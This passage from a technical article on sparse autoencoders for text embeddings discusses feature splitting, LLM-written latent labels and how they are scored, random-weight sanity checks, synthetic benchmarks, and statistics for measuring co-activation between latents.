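Having too many latents also splits single features across several latents, which is called feature splitting. In the shopper experiment, the autoencoder had 300 latents for 75 modes, and at 128 dimensions the median correlation between a latent and its closest mode was only about 0.35. When Kozaczuk and colleagues merged latents whose decoder directions had a cosine similarity above 0.45, the correlation rose to about 0.70. The autoencoder had found the modes but had divided each among several latents. In real embeddings the true number of features is unknown, so no one can be certain which splits are spurious.

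Most researchers expect superposition and make n larger than d by default. But a particular collection may contain fewer features than its embeddings have dimensions. The embedding model may be able to represent features of law, cookery and football, but a collection of astronomy abstracts will use few of them. Kozaczuk and colleagues argue that user embeddings may contain fewer modes than dimensions, and that the dictionary's width should depend on the number of modes. Even then, the modes' directions overlap, so PCA fails and a sparse method still helps. Kozaczuk and colleagues did not test their argument directly, however, because every autoencoder they trained was wider than its embeddings.

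Joh and Yu also trained dictionaries narrower than the 4,096-dimensional embedding. The settings that reliably matched known categories well had 1,024 to 8,192 latents and k between 128 and 512, so even a dictionary a quarter as wide as the embedding can do well. This was a coarse test, because the collections were small and had only 7 to 47 categories. A dictionary with n latents spans at most n dimensions, so it loses any part of an embedding outside that span, regardless of k. That loss probably matters for fine distinctions in a large and varied collection, but it may not matter for broad themes in a few tens of thousands of documents, in which case fewer latents than dimensions is a good first choice.

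One can hold out a tenth of the documents, start with a small dictionary size n and a small k, and keep doubling n as long as the error on the held-out documents falls and few latents stop activating. For 272,000 abstracts with 1,536-dimensional embeddings, one might start with k = 16 and n = 1,536, a smaller n than any O'Neill and colleagues tried. Each latent would then activate on about 2,800 abstracts on average.

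## Naming the latents and testing whether they track real features

A trained autoencoder gives each latent a number and a direction, but no name. A person could name a latent by reading the abstracts on which it fires, but this takes too long for thousands of latents, so language models usually do it. A label that fits well is some evidence that the latent tracks a real feature of the texts. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because latents with random directions can also get good labels, and autoencoders trained on artificial data often miss most of the features in the data.

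### Labels from the strongest abstracts

O'Neill and colleagues use GPT-4o to write the labels and the cheaper GPT-4o mini to test them. For each latent, GPT-4o receives the five abstracts with the highest activations and some random abstracts on which the latent is inactive. They prompt it to list the topics, methods and themes that the active abstracts share, remove any that also appear in the inactive ones, and state, in one to eight words, the simplest explanation that fits. Asking for the simplest explanation improved the results considerably.

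Many of the labels name a subject, such as "Cosmic Microwave Background" or "X-ray reflection spectra". Others describe a kind of paper. The latent labelled "Critique or refutation of theories" activates most strongly on a paper on string theory without de Sitter vacua, one that finds no mass segregation in young star clusters, and one that rules out a candidate for dark matter.

GPT-4o mini then receives the label and six new abstracts, one at a time. Three come at random from all the abstracts that activate the latent, and three from those that do not. For each abstract it returns a confidence c between −1 (certainly inactive) and +1 (certainly active). The score is the Pearson correlation between these confidences and the truth y, which is +1 or −1:

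r = Σ(cᵢ − c̄)(yᵢ − ȳ) / √( Σ(cᵢ − c̄)² · Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)² )

Here c̄ and ȳ are averages over the six abstracts. O'Neill and colleagues also compute an F1 score, for which any positive confidence counts as a prediction that the latent fires:

F1 = 2·TP / (2·TP + FP + FN)

TP is the number of active abstracts that the model identifies, FP the number of false alarms and FN the number of misses.

The median correlation was 0.65 to 0.71 for the machine-learning dictionaries and 0.85 to 0.98 for the astrophysics ones. It rose as k and n fell, probably because smaller dictionaries learn coarser features that are easier to describe. The gap between the two fields may come from their vocabulary. A random machine-learning abstract may well touch on regression or neural networks, which makes labels in that field harder to apply, while a random astrophysics abstract rarely mentions X-ray reflection.

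### What six abstracts can show

Suppose the confidences are 0.9, 0.8 and −0.2 on the active abstracts, and −0.9, −0.7 and −0.8 on the inactive ones. The model has missed one active abstract and classified the rest correctly. The correlation is 0.88 and F1 is 0.8. If the confidence on the third abstract were 0.2 instead of −0.2, the correlation would be 0.95 and F1 would be 1.

With three active and three inactive abstracts, F1 can take only eleven values. The three highest are 1 (no mistakes), 0.86 (one false alarm) and 0.8 (one miss). O'Neill and colleagues include a latent in their feature graph only if its F1 and correlation are both at least 0.8, so two mistakes on the six abstracts exclude it.

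Each score therefore depends heavily on luck. A label that leads to the right answer on 80 per cent of abstracts will score a perfect F1 about 26 per cent of the time, make one mistake 39 per cent of the time and fail the threshold in the remaining 34 per cent. The median over thousands of latents is much steadier than any one score, so it gives some information about a dictionary as a whole. But a researcher who wants to rely on a particular latent needs more abstracts. With 100 abstracts, the standard error of an 80 per cent success rate is 4 percentage points, compared with 16 with six. O'Neill and colleagues kept the number low because of the cost of the language models.

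The score also depends on the model that tests the labels. On a sample of 50 latents, O'Neill and colleagues tried the older GPT-3.5 Turbo both for writing labels and for testing them. When it was the tester, the scores were about the same whether it or GPT-4o had written the labels. They conclude that predicting the activation is harder than writing the label. A low score may therefore mean that the tester misapplied a good label, and a stronger tester would probably raise some of the scores.

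### What the labels miss

The typical latent in the smallest astrophysics dictionary fires on about 520 abstracts, so a label based on the five that activate it most strongly reflects about 1 per cent of them. O'Neill and colleagues list this as a limitation, since the label may miss patterns at weaker activations.

Even the abstracts that activate a latent most strongly can leave its meaning unclear. One of their examples of a perfectly interpretable latent, with a correlation above 0.99, is labeled "Gibbs Sampling and Variants". Gibbs sampling draws random samples from a complicated distribution. Of the three strongest abstracts, only the first has Gibbs sampling in its title. The other two titles refer to the Gibbs algorithm, which is a learning method, and to pruning neural networks with Gibbs distributions. The latent may track the family of distributions behind all three, or only the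 name Gibbs. Six random abstracts are unlikely to show which, because almost any abstract that mentions Gibbs will activate the latent.

The test also often gives high scores to labels that are too broad. Suppose a latent fires only on abstracts about black holes in binary stars, which make up 1 per cent of a collection, but its label is "black holes", which fits 5 per cent. The three active abstracts all fit the label. Each inactive abstract has about a 4 per cent chance of fitting it, so 88 per cent of the time none of the three inactive abstracts fits, and a careful tester gives the label a perfect score. Yet the latent is inactive on four out of five abstracts about black holes. Drawing some of the inactive abstracts from those that fit the label would expose the problem.

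GPT-4o's labels also depend on the wording of the prompt, which states that every text comes from one field and that the label should name a highly specific concept from that field. O'Neill and colleagues compared their astrophysics and machine-learning dictionaries and found ten pairs of latents whose directions had a cosine similarity above 0.95 but whose labels had little in common. One pair was labeled "Substructure in dark matter and galaxies" and "Subgraphs and their representations". Both latents may track something like parts within a larger structure, and the prompt may have led GPT-4o to name an example from each latent's own field.

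### Autoencoders with random parts

A good score could also arise without the autoencoder having learned much. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested this by training autoencoders in which some of the weights stay random. They worked with the internal activations of language models, mainly the twelfth layer of Gemma-2-2B, and with dictionaries of 73,728 latents. They used three baselines:

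- In the frozen decoder, every latent keeps the random direction it started with, and only the encoder and the offsets learn.
- In the soft-frozen decoder, each direction can move, but its cosine similarity with its random starting direction has to stay at 0.8 or above.
- In the frozen encoder, the rows that determine each latent's pre-activation stay random, and training adjusts only the activation threshold and the decoder.

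They then compared the baselines with normally trained autoencoders on four measures. Explained variance is the share of variation that the reconstruction captures. The interpretability score is much like that of O'Neill and colleagues, but uses 50 active and 50 inactive passages for each latent. For probing, they picked the one latent that best separates texts with and without a concept, such as positive sentiment, and measured how accurately a simple classifier detects the concept from that latent alone, where guessing gives 0.5. For editing, they copied latent values from one word to another, for example from "Tokyo" to "Paris", and checked whether the language model changed the country it named while still giving the right language.

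The best baseline scored 0.87 on interpretability, compared with 0.90 for the trained autoencoder. The table gives the other results for BatchTopK autoencoders with about 160 active latents.

| Autoencoder | Explained variance | Probing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

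On each measure, some baseline comes close to the trained autoencoder, but none does so on all of them. The frozen decoder comes closest on probing and the soft-frozen one on editing, but each does much worse on the other task. Across two layers of Gemma and one of Llama-3-8B, the trained autoencoders had significantly higher explained variance in all 30 comparisons, better probing in 21 and better editing in 20.

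How surprising the results are depends on how random the baselines are. The soft-frozen decoder does best overall. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance of an arbitrary feature lying within a cosine of 0.8 of any starting direction is below 10⁻³¹⁵. This rules out close matches with real features, but not partial ones. Because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1, a latent can keep a cosine of 0.8 with its starting direction and still reach 0.6 with a feature at right angles to that direction. Two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of only about 0.02, so the soft-frozen decoder can learn a good deal. When Korznikov and colleagues raised the limit from 0.8 to 0.95, which allows a cosine of at most 0.31 with such a feature, the probing score fell only from 0.66 to 0.64 and the editing score from 0.73 to 0.68.

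The two baselines with restricted decoders still have fully trained encoders. A label describes when a latent fires, and the encoder determines that. An encoder could learn to detect a real feature while the decoder direction stays random, and the latent's label would then be accurate. Freezing the encoder is a harsher test, and label scores were lower there, with only about 30 per cent of latents scoring above 0.7. The frozen encoder's probing score of 0.64 may partly reflect the number of latents, because among tens of thousands of random latents a few will correlate with almost any concept.

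The baselines show that high scores on these measures do not prove that the learned directions are the model's own features. This does not mean that trained autoencoders learn nothing, and Korznikov and colleagues describe their results as a criticism of evaluation methods rather than a verdict on sparse autoencoders.

Nobody seems to have run the same comparison on text embeddings. The nearest equivalent is the satellite study by Benson and colleagues, where the gap in reconstruction between random and learned directions was much larger on one dataset than in Gemma. For the astrophysics labels, we don't know what correlation an autoencoder with a frozen decoder or encoder would get. If it were 0.8, a median of 0.85 would be weak evidence that the trained latents track real features. An autoencoder for a few hundred thousand embeddings is small, so training three more would take little compute.

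### Artificial data with known features

With artificial data, researchers can check directly which features an autoencoder recovers. Korznikov and colleagues generated 100-dimensional vectors from 3,200 random feature directions, with about 20 active at a time. They set the autoencoders to match, with 3,200 latents and about 20 active. When all features were equally common, BatchTopK, JumpReLU (which learns a threshold for each latent) and a nested design called Matryoshka explained about 67 per cent of the variance but recovered almost none of the features. Counting any cosine similarity above 0.8 as a match, BatchTopK found 3 of the 3,200 features, while plain TopK found 99.9 per cent of them.

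In a more realistic version, the features ranged from very common to extremely rare. All four designs explained about 71 per cent of the variance. TopK recovered 43 per cent of the features and the other three only 7 to 9 per cent, nearly all of them among the most common.

So an autoencoder can explain most of the variance while getting nearly all the directions wrong. These data contained no noise, and the true dictionary could have explained all of the variance, so 71 per cent was a poor result. With real embeddings, nobody knows how much the true dictionary would explain, so a figure like 71 or even 91 per cent is hard to interpret.

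The test was also unusually hard. It had 20 features active at once in 100 dimensions, while the sparsest dictionaries of O'Neill and colleagues use 16 latents at a time in 1,536 dimensions. Over a third of the features in the realistic version would appear in fewer than 30 of 272,000 abstracts, too few to learn from. TopK's success is encouraging for work on embeddings, where it is the usual choice. But on real activations, the frozen versions of TopK came as close to the trained version as the frozen versions of other designs did to theirs.

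*SynthSAEBench* is larger and closer to real data. It has 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, with about 34 active at a time. About two thirds of the features form trees in which a child can be active only when its parent is, and siblings, such as "dog" and "bird", are never active together. Features in different trees are weakly correlated. The autoencoders have only 4,096 latents because real models probably also have more features than an autoencoder has latents.

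Each latent was scored on how well it detects the feature closest to its direction. The best design, Matryoshka, reached an average F1 of about 0.88. Simple classifiers trained on the correct answers for the 4,096 most common features reached 0.97, so the vectors contained information that the autoencoders failed to extract. With more active latents, the autoencoders missed fewer occurrences of a feature but raised more false alarms.

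The design with the best reconstruction scored poorly on feature recovery. It chooses its latents one after another, each time the one that best fits what is left of the vector. When the features were packed into fewer dimensions, its reconstruction improved but its latents matched the features less well. It was using the accidental overlaps between features to fit the vectors. This is another reason not to choose between dictionaries by reconstruction error alone.

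Korznikov and colleagues tested their four designs on the same benchmark. With k = 20, the average cosine similarity between a true feature and its closest latent was 0.64 for TopK and 0.32 for BatchTopK. With k = 100, it was 0.83 for TopK and 0.49 for BatchTopK. BatchTopK may therefore find the wrong directions more often than TopK, despite its flexibility.

### Latents with the right direction that never fire

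Matching directions is not a complete test either. Bal (2026) found this in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* with a much smaller model, which compresses 32 artificial features into 8 dimensions and keeps 22 of them. Bal trained TopK autoencoders with 128 latents on the compressed vectors and matched every feature to the latent with the most similar direction, then presented each feature alone and checked whether its latent fired.

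With k = 4, all 22 features had a match with a cosine of at least 0.9, but two of the matched latents never fired for their feature. In both cases, the small model had stored the feature in a direction nearly opposite to another feature's, and the autoencoder used one latent for the pair. Because activations cannot be negative, each of these latents fired for only one feature of its pair. Bal's matching ignores the sign of the cosine, as is common, so it counted all four features as recovered. Requiring a positive cosine would have removed the two false matches, but those two features would still have had no latents of their own.

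In a poorer autoencoder, with k = 13, some latents had roughly the right direction but repeatedly failed to rank in the top k. The paper's abstract reports that up to 77 per cent of matched latents never fired, but this refers to 17 of all 22 pairs, and only one of the 17 had passed the 0.9 threshold. In a rerun with stricter numerical settings, 18 pairs passed, and the latents in 3 of them (17 per cent) never fired. The original runs had recovered only about 11 per cent of the features at k = 13, so results for this setting vary greatly from run to run.

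Bal also examined a published autoencoder for GPT-2, using 83 concepts defined by short sets of sentences. Only seven concepts had a latent with a cosine similarity of at least 0.5, and one of those seven latents never fired. One latent was the closest match for eight concepts, including astronomy, cryptography and law. Every concept has a closest latent, however poor the match, so a list of closest matches without the similarities can be misleading.

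The corresponding check for embeddings takes little effort if some documents already have subject tags. One can count how often the supposed latent for a subject fires on the documents with that tag. This reveals the tagged documents that the latent misses, which a label test can't do because it only checks whether the documents that activate the latent share a subject.

### Splitting and absorption

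A latent with an accurate label can still cover less than the label suggests. One reason is feature splitting, where a larger dictionary replaces a broad latent with several narrower ones. O'Neill and colleagues looked for feature splitting in astrophysics dictionaries of 3,072, 6,144 and 9,216 latents. They matched each latent in a larger dictionary to the latent in a smaller one with the most similar decoder direction.

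Periodicity is the paper's clearest example of a feature splitting. The smallest dictionary has a general latent for periodicity or its detection. The larger two keep this latent and add narrower ones, and only the largest has one for "Quasiperiodic oscillations in blazars", which are galaxies with a jet pointed at the Earth. Other features did not split. Each dictionary has a single latent for O-type stars, the hottest class of ordinary stars, and the cosine similarities between these latents are above 0.98.

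The comparison can also produce false families. Two latents in the largest dictionary had the same nearest neighbour in a smaller one, "Luminous Blue Variables", a type of unstable star. One was about Lemaître-Tolman-Bondi models, which describe the universe, and the other was about Lyman break galaxies. Their similarity to the star latent was low, and the three subjects have little in common except similar abbreviations (LBV, LTB and LBG). O'Neill and colleagues suspect that the embeddings reflect this similarity in spelling.

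They also tested whether the splits form a consistent tree. For a latent in the smallest dictionary, they found its descendants in the largest one twice, once directly and once through the middle dictionary. The two sets agreed perfectly for some groups, most of which had three latents or fewer. For the rest, the overlap ranged from 0 to about 60 per cent. Part of the disagreement may arise because the dictionaries differ in k, the number of active latents (16, 32 and 64), as well as in size.

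Feature absorption is harder to notice, because the broad latent stays in the dictionary but stops firing on some of the abstracts it should fire on. Suppose "galaxy" has the direction (1, 0) and "spiral" the direction (0, 1). An abstract about elliptical galaxies has the embedding (1, 0). Every spiral is a galaxy, so an abstract about spirals has the embedding (1, 1). A dictionary with the two true directions needs two latents to reconstruct the second abstract. A dictionary with (1, 0) and (0.71, 0.71) needs only one, with an activation of 1.41, and the reconstruction is just as exact. This frees a place in the top k for another latent, so training favours the second dictionary. Its first latent still looks like a "galaxy" latent, since the abstracts that activate it most are all about galaxies, but it doesn't fire on abstracts about spirals.

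According to Bal's summary of earlier work on language models, this happens wherever features form a hierarchy, and changing the size or sparsity of the autoencoder does not prevent it. A graph based on co-activation therefore misses the edge between "galaxy" and "spiral galaxy", where the connection is strongest. Some later methods fix this by learning the hierarchy along with the features.

### A theory of atomic features

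If latents split and absorb one another as dictionaries grow, it is unclear whether any particular set of latents is the right one. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) argue that there may be such a set, and that larger dictionaries recover more of it. They assume that every embedding is an exact sum of at most K directions, with positive strengths, from a fixed set of M directions that they call atomic features. They also assume that these directions differ enough for the strengths to be recoverable.

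Peng and colleagues' first theorem concerns alternative dictionaries that reproduce every embedding exactly. None can do so with fewer than K active directions per input, and any with fewer than M directions in total needs at least 2K active directions on some input. The proof requires every combination of K features to occur, in sufficiently varied strengths. No real collection of texts comes close to this, since nobody has written about most combinations of subjects, so the theorem describes an ideal case. They also point out that the theorem does not prove that atomic features exist.

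The second theorem is closer to practice and covers dictionaries too small to hold all M features. If k is about right and the reconstruction error is close to the best possible, such a dictionary recovers the most common features rather than blends of features, and a larger one adds the next most common. With an adjustment, the result also holds for hierarchies, in which a child feature never occurs without its parent.

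This leads to predictions that differ from the usual account of splitting. Peng and colleagues tested them on two recent text encoders, gemini-embedding-2 and llama-embed-nemotron-8b, with dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents:

- Features found by a small dictionary should persist in all larger ones. About 70 per cent of those found with 4,096 latents had a match in every one of the five larger dictionaries.
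- Dictionaries trained on different texts should share the features that are common in both. Between pairs of dictionaries trained on five different collections, 26 to 59 per cent of features matched. For principal component analysis the figure was mostly 0 and never above 15 per cent.
- Broad features that disappear through splitting should come back when the dictionary is large enough. In three hierarchies (word prefixes, places and biological species), recovery at every level was best with 65,536 or 131,072 latents, and in some cases a parent became harder to find at middling sizes before it returned.

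This is the most direct evidence so far that dictionaries for text embeddings contain something stable, and it conflicts with the view that larger dictionaries do not reduce absorption. That view comes from work on language models, so each finding may hold for its own kind of data. Dictionaries this large are hard to use with small collections, however. With 272,000 abstracts, 65,536 latents and k = 16, the average latent would fire on only 66 abstracts. A specialised collection also contains fewer features, so its parent features might reappear in a smaller dictionary, but nobody has tested this.

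The earlier results of O'Neill and colleagues are partly consistent with the theory. With k = 16, over 1,100 of the 3,072 latents in the smallest dictionary had close matches (a cosine above 0.95) in both larger ones. The number fell sharply at higher k, as it might if those dictionaries used more latents per abstract than an abstract has features. Most latents had no good match between the astrophysics and machine-learning dictionaries. The exceptions included latents for machine-learning methods used in astronomy, which matched with an average cosine of 0.59. When O'Neill and colleagues gave these astrophysics latents the labels of their machine-learning counterparts, the average correlation score fell by only 0.07.

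### Different random seeds

Each training run starts from random weights set by the random seed. Peng and colleagues acknowledge earlier findings that autoencoders trained on the same data with different seeds learn different features, and Korznikov and colleagues list sensitivity to the starting weights as a known weakness of the method. A graph built from a single run may therefore contain nodes that another run would not reproduce.

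If the theory of atomic features is right, two runs should agree on the common features and differ mainly on rare ones, where chance determines which features get a latent. Korznikov and colleagues suggest instead that autoencoders make small adjustments to their random initial directions and mostly learn how to combine them, in which case two runs should disagree about common features too. In one of their runs, explained variance had reached 0.82 after a tenth of the training, close to its final value of 0.86, while most directions still had a cosine of about 0.8 or more with their starting points.

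To find out which applies to a given collection, one can train the autoencoder twice with different seeds, match the latents by cosine similarity and plot the similarity against the firing rate. In *SynthSAEBench*, the scores for most designs hardly varied across five seeds, but similar scores don't show that two runs found the same latents, because equally accurate dictionaries can contain different ones. Until someone publishes such a comparison for text embeddings, it is safest to build a graph only from latents that appear in both runs.

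### Features that occur together

The theorems of Peng and colleagues require some inputs where one feature of a pair is active without the other. If two features always occur together, the data contain only their sum, and no method can determine how to divide it. Features that often but not always occur together are also a problem.

Let A and B be features of equal strength at right angles to each other. Each occurs alone with probability a, and both occur together with probability c. The dictionary has two latents, but only one may be active on each input (k = 1). If the latents point along A and B, the inputs with both features lose one of them. Turning the first latent towards B by an angle θ improves those inputs and makes the inputs with A alone slightly worse. The expected squared error is

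a·sin²θ + c·(1 − sin 2θ)

which is lowest when tan 2θ = 2c/a. The best angle is above zero whenever c is, so any co-occurrence at all pulls the latent away from the true direction.

| Share of A's inputs that also contain B | Best angle θ | Cosine similarity with A |
|---|---|---|
| 9% | 5.7° | 0.995 |
| 33% | 22.5° | 0.92 |
| 50% | 31.7° | 0.85 |
| 83% | 42.1° | 0.74 |

A little co-occurrence does almost no harm. Once the share of co-occurrence passes about 39 per cent, the latent's cosine falls below 0.9 and it would no longer count as a match in Bal's test. At 83 per cent, it has nearly become a latent for "A and B".

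Allowing two active latents removes the need for this compromise, because the true directions then reconstruct every input exactly. But any pair of directions slightly more than a right angle apart does too, because each single feature can then be a mixture of both latents. The true directions are the only solution if inputs containing only A or only B must each use a single latent. Setting k too high can therefore also blur features. In Bal's model, where only one or two features are active on average, raising k from 4 to 9 reduced the error from 0.0106 to 0.0006 but cut the share of recovered features from 100 to 23 per cent.

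In the larger-scale experiments of *SynthSAEBench*, stronger correlations between features improved reconstruction but slightly worsened the detection of individual features. This fits earlier findings that autoencoders mix correlated features into a single latent.

A co-activation graph is distorted most for features that often occur together, where it should be most informative. In the example with k = 1, the tilted latent fires alone on every input that contains both A and B. The two latents never fire together, so the graph has no edge between them, even if the features occur together more often than apart. Their relation shows up only in the direction of the tilted latent, and perhaps in a label that names both subjects.

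## Measuring how two latents are related

Two latents can have similar directions and still never fire together, so "related" needs a precise definition before anyone draws a graph. Latents don't interact in the reconstruction, though researchers often describe them as interacting. The decoder only adds up directions, so raising one latent's activation by δ moves the reconstruction by δ times that latent's direction, regardless of the other latents' activations. O'Neill and colleagues note, when editing search queries, that changing a latent and then decoding has the same effect as adding a multiple of its direction.

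"Interaction" can therefore mean one of four things:

- Two latents fire on the same documents more or less often than chance predicts.
- Their decoder directions are similar.
- One latent still helps to predict the other after all the remaining latents have been taken into account.
- Changing both latents alters some output by more or less than the sum of the two separate changes.

The last relation holds when y(both) − y(A alone) − y(B alone) + y(neither) is nonzero, where y is the output. This expression is always zero when y is the reconstruction, but it can be nonzero when y is the cosine similarity between two embeddings, because cosine similarity involves products and a division by length. The other three relations can be measured from the codes and the dictionary alone.

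### Counting shared documents

In a hypothetical set of 10,000 documents, latent A, perhaps for exoplanets, fires on 1,000, and latent B, perhaps for planets found by microlensing, fires on 100. Both fire on 80. If the two were independent, they would fire together on about 1,000 × 100 / 10,000 = 10 documents, so they fire together 8 times as often as expected by chance.

For comparison, latent E fires on 8,000 documents, and B also fires on 80 of them, exactly the number expected by chance. Latents C and D each fire on 100 documents and fire together on 30, when only 1 would be expected by chance. In the table, N is the total number of documents, n_A and n_B are the numbers on which each latent fires, and n_AB is the number on which both fire.

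| Measure | Formula | A and B | E and B | C and D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Co-activation count | n_AB | 80 | 80 | 30 |
| Conditional rate, given the rarer latent | n_AB / n_B | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.30 |
| Conditional rate, given the commoner latent | n_AB / n_A | 0.08 | 0.01 | 0.30 |
| Overlap coefficient | n_AB / min(n_A, n_B) | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.30 |
| Jaccard similarity | n_AB / (n_A + n_B − n_AB) | 0.078 | 0.010 | 0.176 |
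| Ratio to chance | N·n_AB / (n_A·n_B) | 8 | 1 | 30 |
| Phi coefficient | see below | 0.23 | 0 | 0.29 |
| Normalised mutual information | see below | 0.43 | 0 | 0.59 |

Phi is the ordinary correlation coefficient, computed on zeros and ones. With n₁₁ for documents on which both latents fire, n₀₀ for neither, and n₁₀ and n₀₁ for only one of them,

φ = (n₁₁n₀₀ − n₁₀n₀₁) / √( n_A(N − n_A) · n_B(N − n_B) )

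For A and B this is (80 × 8,980 − 920 × 20) / √(1,000 × 9,000 × 100 × 9,900), or 0.23. Normalised pointwise mutual information (NPMI) is the logarithm of the ratio to chance, divided by its largest possible value for that many shared documents:

NPMI = ln( N·n_AB / (n_A·n_B) ) / ( −ln(n_AB / N) )

Normalized pointwise mutual information ranges from −1 for latents that never fire together, through 0 for independent latents, to 1 for latents that always fire together. For A and B, it is ln 8 / −ln 0.008 = 0.43.

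The count and the overlap coefficient are the same for A and B as for E and B, even though E and B are unrelated. Neither measure corrects for how often the more common latent fires overall. A conditional rate has the same weakness because it corrects for only one of the two firing rates.

Jaccard similarity gives the unrelated pair a low score, but mainly because E is so much more common than B. Any difference in firing rates lowers the score. Even if B never fired without A, their Jaccard similarity would be only 0.1, so the measure works poorly for finding narrow subjects inside broad ones. The Dice score, which divides twice the shared count by n_A + n_B, always ranks pairs in the same order as Jaccard.

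Phi and NPMI correct for both latents' firing rates, but they too have ceilings. Even if B never fired without A, phi would reach only 0.30 and NPMI only 0.50. NPMI is also unreliable for very rare latents, because two latents that each fire once, on the same document, get the maximum score of 1.

Another measure, the simple matching coefficient, is the share of documents on which both latents fire or neither fires. With sparse codes, it measures almost only how rarely the latents fire. It is 0.91 for A and B, but 0.98 for two unrelated latents that each fire on 1 per cent of documents.

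These measures record only whether a latent fires, not how strongly. O'Neill and colleagues therefore also compute an activation similarity, which sums the product of two latents' activations over all documents. A few documents with very strong activations can dominate this sum.

None of the measures can reliably detect when rare latents avoid each other. If C and D never fired together, their phi would be −0.01, which looks like no relation. Chance predicts only one shared document, so finding none is not evidence of avoidance. The typical latent in O'Neill and colleagues' smallest astrophysics dictionary fires on about 520 of 272,000 abstracts, so two such latents would also coincide on only about one abstract by chance.

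### Which edges appear and which way they point

A graph needs a cut-off, and which pairs pass it depends on the measure. O'Neill and colleagues divide the co-activation count by the firing count of one of the two latents and keep values above 0.1. For A and B, dividing by B's count gives 0.80, which produces an edge, but dividing by A's count gives 0.08, which does not. Dividing by B's count also produces an edge between E and B, which are unrelated. A cut-off of 0.1 on Jaccard similarity removes the edge between A and B and keeps the one between C and D. A cut-off of 0.2 on phi keeps both edges and removes the one between E and B.

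The order of the pairs also depends on the measure. A and B are more closely related than C and D by conditional rate, but less closely by Jaccard, phi and NPMI. The high rate of A given B is the relevant number for checking whether a narrow subject belongs to a broad one, provided that rate is well above A's overall rate of 0.10. Phi or NPMI is better for finding subjects that mostly occur together.

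Jaccard, phi and NPMI are symmetric, so they can't give the direction of an arrow between two latents. Comparing conditional rates only shows which latent is more common, because both rates have the same numerator and their ratio is always n_A / n_B. Here, A fires on 80 per cent of B's documents and B fires on 8 per cent of A's, so A is 10 times as common as B. Whether the arrow then runs from A to B, meaning "broader than", or from B to A, meaning "implies", is a convention. O'Neill and colleagues draw it from the more common latent to the rarer one. Neither convention makes the arrow a causal claim.

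### Similar directions

The cosine similarity of two decoder directions depends only on the dictionary, so computing it requires no documents. It therefore doesn't directly measure how often the two latents fire together. If a "galaxy" latent doesn't fire on spiral galaxies because another latent has absorbed them, the two can have a cosine of 0.71 and never fire together, while two latents with orthogonal directions may fire together on every document.

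In *The Geometry of Concepts*, Li, Michaud and colleagues (2025) examined how far the two kinds of relation agree in practice. They used a sparse autoencoder with about 16,000 latents, trained on layer 12 of the language model Gemma-2-2B, and ran it on 50,000 documents from the Pile, a large public collection of texts. On average, 41 latents fired on each token. They counted two latents as co-occurring if both had an activation above 1 within the same block of 256 tokens, so their counts describe passages rather than single words.

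From these counts they computed five measures (simple matching, Jaccard, Dice, overlap and phi) and used each to sort the latents into clusters. They then clustered the latents by decoder cosine alone and measured how well the two sets of clusters agreed. They also trained a simple classifier to predict a latent's co-activation cluster from its direction.

Phi gave the best agreement on both tests. The match between the two clusterings was 954 standard deviations above the average for shuffled labels, and the classifier was 74 standard deviations better than with random directions. These figures rule out chance, but with so many latents even weak agreement would be far above chance. The clusters were also very broad. With two clusters, one contained mostly latents for code and mathematics, and the other latents for English prose. With three, the prose latents split roughly into a cluster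 for dialogue and short messages and a cluster for scientific papers.

Li and colleagues found that pairs of latents with a higher cosine also tended to have a higher phi. This tendency was weaker in layer 0, at the start of the model, than in layer 12, so it depends on what the model has computed by that layer.

The evidence from text embeddings is less favourable to cosine. O'Neill and colleagues reordered their decoder matrices in two ways to group similar directions and found no meaningful clusters, although their co-activation counts did show groups. They also matched machine-learning latents between their two dictionaries. The pair for artificial neural networks had a cosine of 0.64 but an activation similarity of only 0.02, while two latents about automation had a cosine of 0.90 and an activation similarity of 0.77. These pairs come from separately trained dictionaries, so they are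 weaker evidence about latents within one dictionary.

Cosine and co-activation may agree partly because the autoencoder can tilt a latent towards features that often occur with the one it represents. *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) varied the correlation between one feature and four others in artificial data. It found that latents tilted towards the other feature when the correlation was positive, away from it when the correlation was negative, and not at all when there was no correlation. If so, a high cosine does not independently confirm a high phi.

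### Dependence after accounting for other latents

Suppose a latent for galaxy clusters fires on 1,000 of the 10,000 documents. A latent for hot gas and one for gravitational lensing each fire on 500 of those 1,000, independently of each other, and on no other documents. They fire together on 250 documents, ten times as many as expected by chance over the whole collection, and their phi is 0.47, twice that of A and B. But among the documents on galaxy clusters, 250 is exactly the number expected by chance, so gas and lensing are related only through the subject they share.

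Sparse regression can separate such indirect relations from direct ones. It predicts one latent from all the others,

f_A ≈ β₀ + β_B f_B + β_C f_C + …

and chooses the coefficients that minimise the squared error plus a penalty λ(|β_B| + |β_C| + …), which sets most of them to zero. In the example, with activations of 0 or 1 and a very small penalty, the prediction for gas gives the galaxy-cluster latent a coefficient of about 0.5 and the lensing latent one of about 0. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) applies sparse regression to the latents of a language model in order to find such dependencies, because testing them by intervention is too expensive when there are so many latents.

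Regression can only account for latents that the dictionary contains. If it has no latent for galaxy clusters, gas and lensing again appear directly related. When several latents carry nearly the same information, as after feature splitting, the penalty may arbitrarily keep one and drop the rest. A linear formula can also miss a latent that fires only when exactly one of two others does. The result also depends on which latent is being predicted. With only A and B in the model and no penalty, the coefficient is 0.71 for predicting A from B and 0.08 for predicting B from A. Testing whether a coefficient exceeds what chance would produce requires control data.

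Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, take a symmetric approach based on the Ising model from physics. They write s = +1 for a latent that fires and −1 for one that doesn't, and fit the probability of each pattern of firing as

p(s) ∝ exp( Σ J_ij s_i s_j + Σ h_i s_i )

where the first sum covers every pair once. The terms h absorb the latents' firing rates, and each coupling J describes how two latents depend on each other given all the rest. With only two latents, J is a quarter of the logarithm of n₁₁n₀₀ / (n₁₀n₀₁), which is 0.92 for A and B and 0 for E and B.

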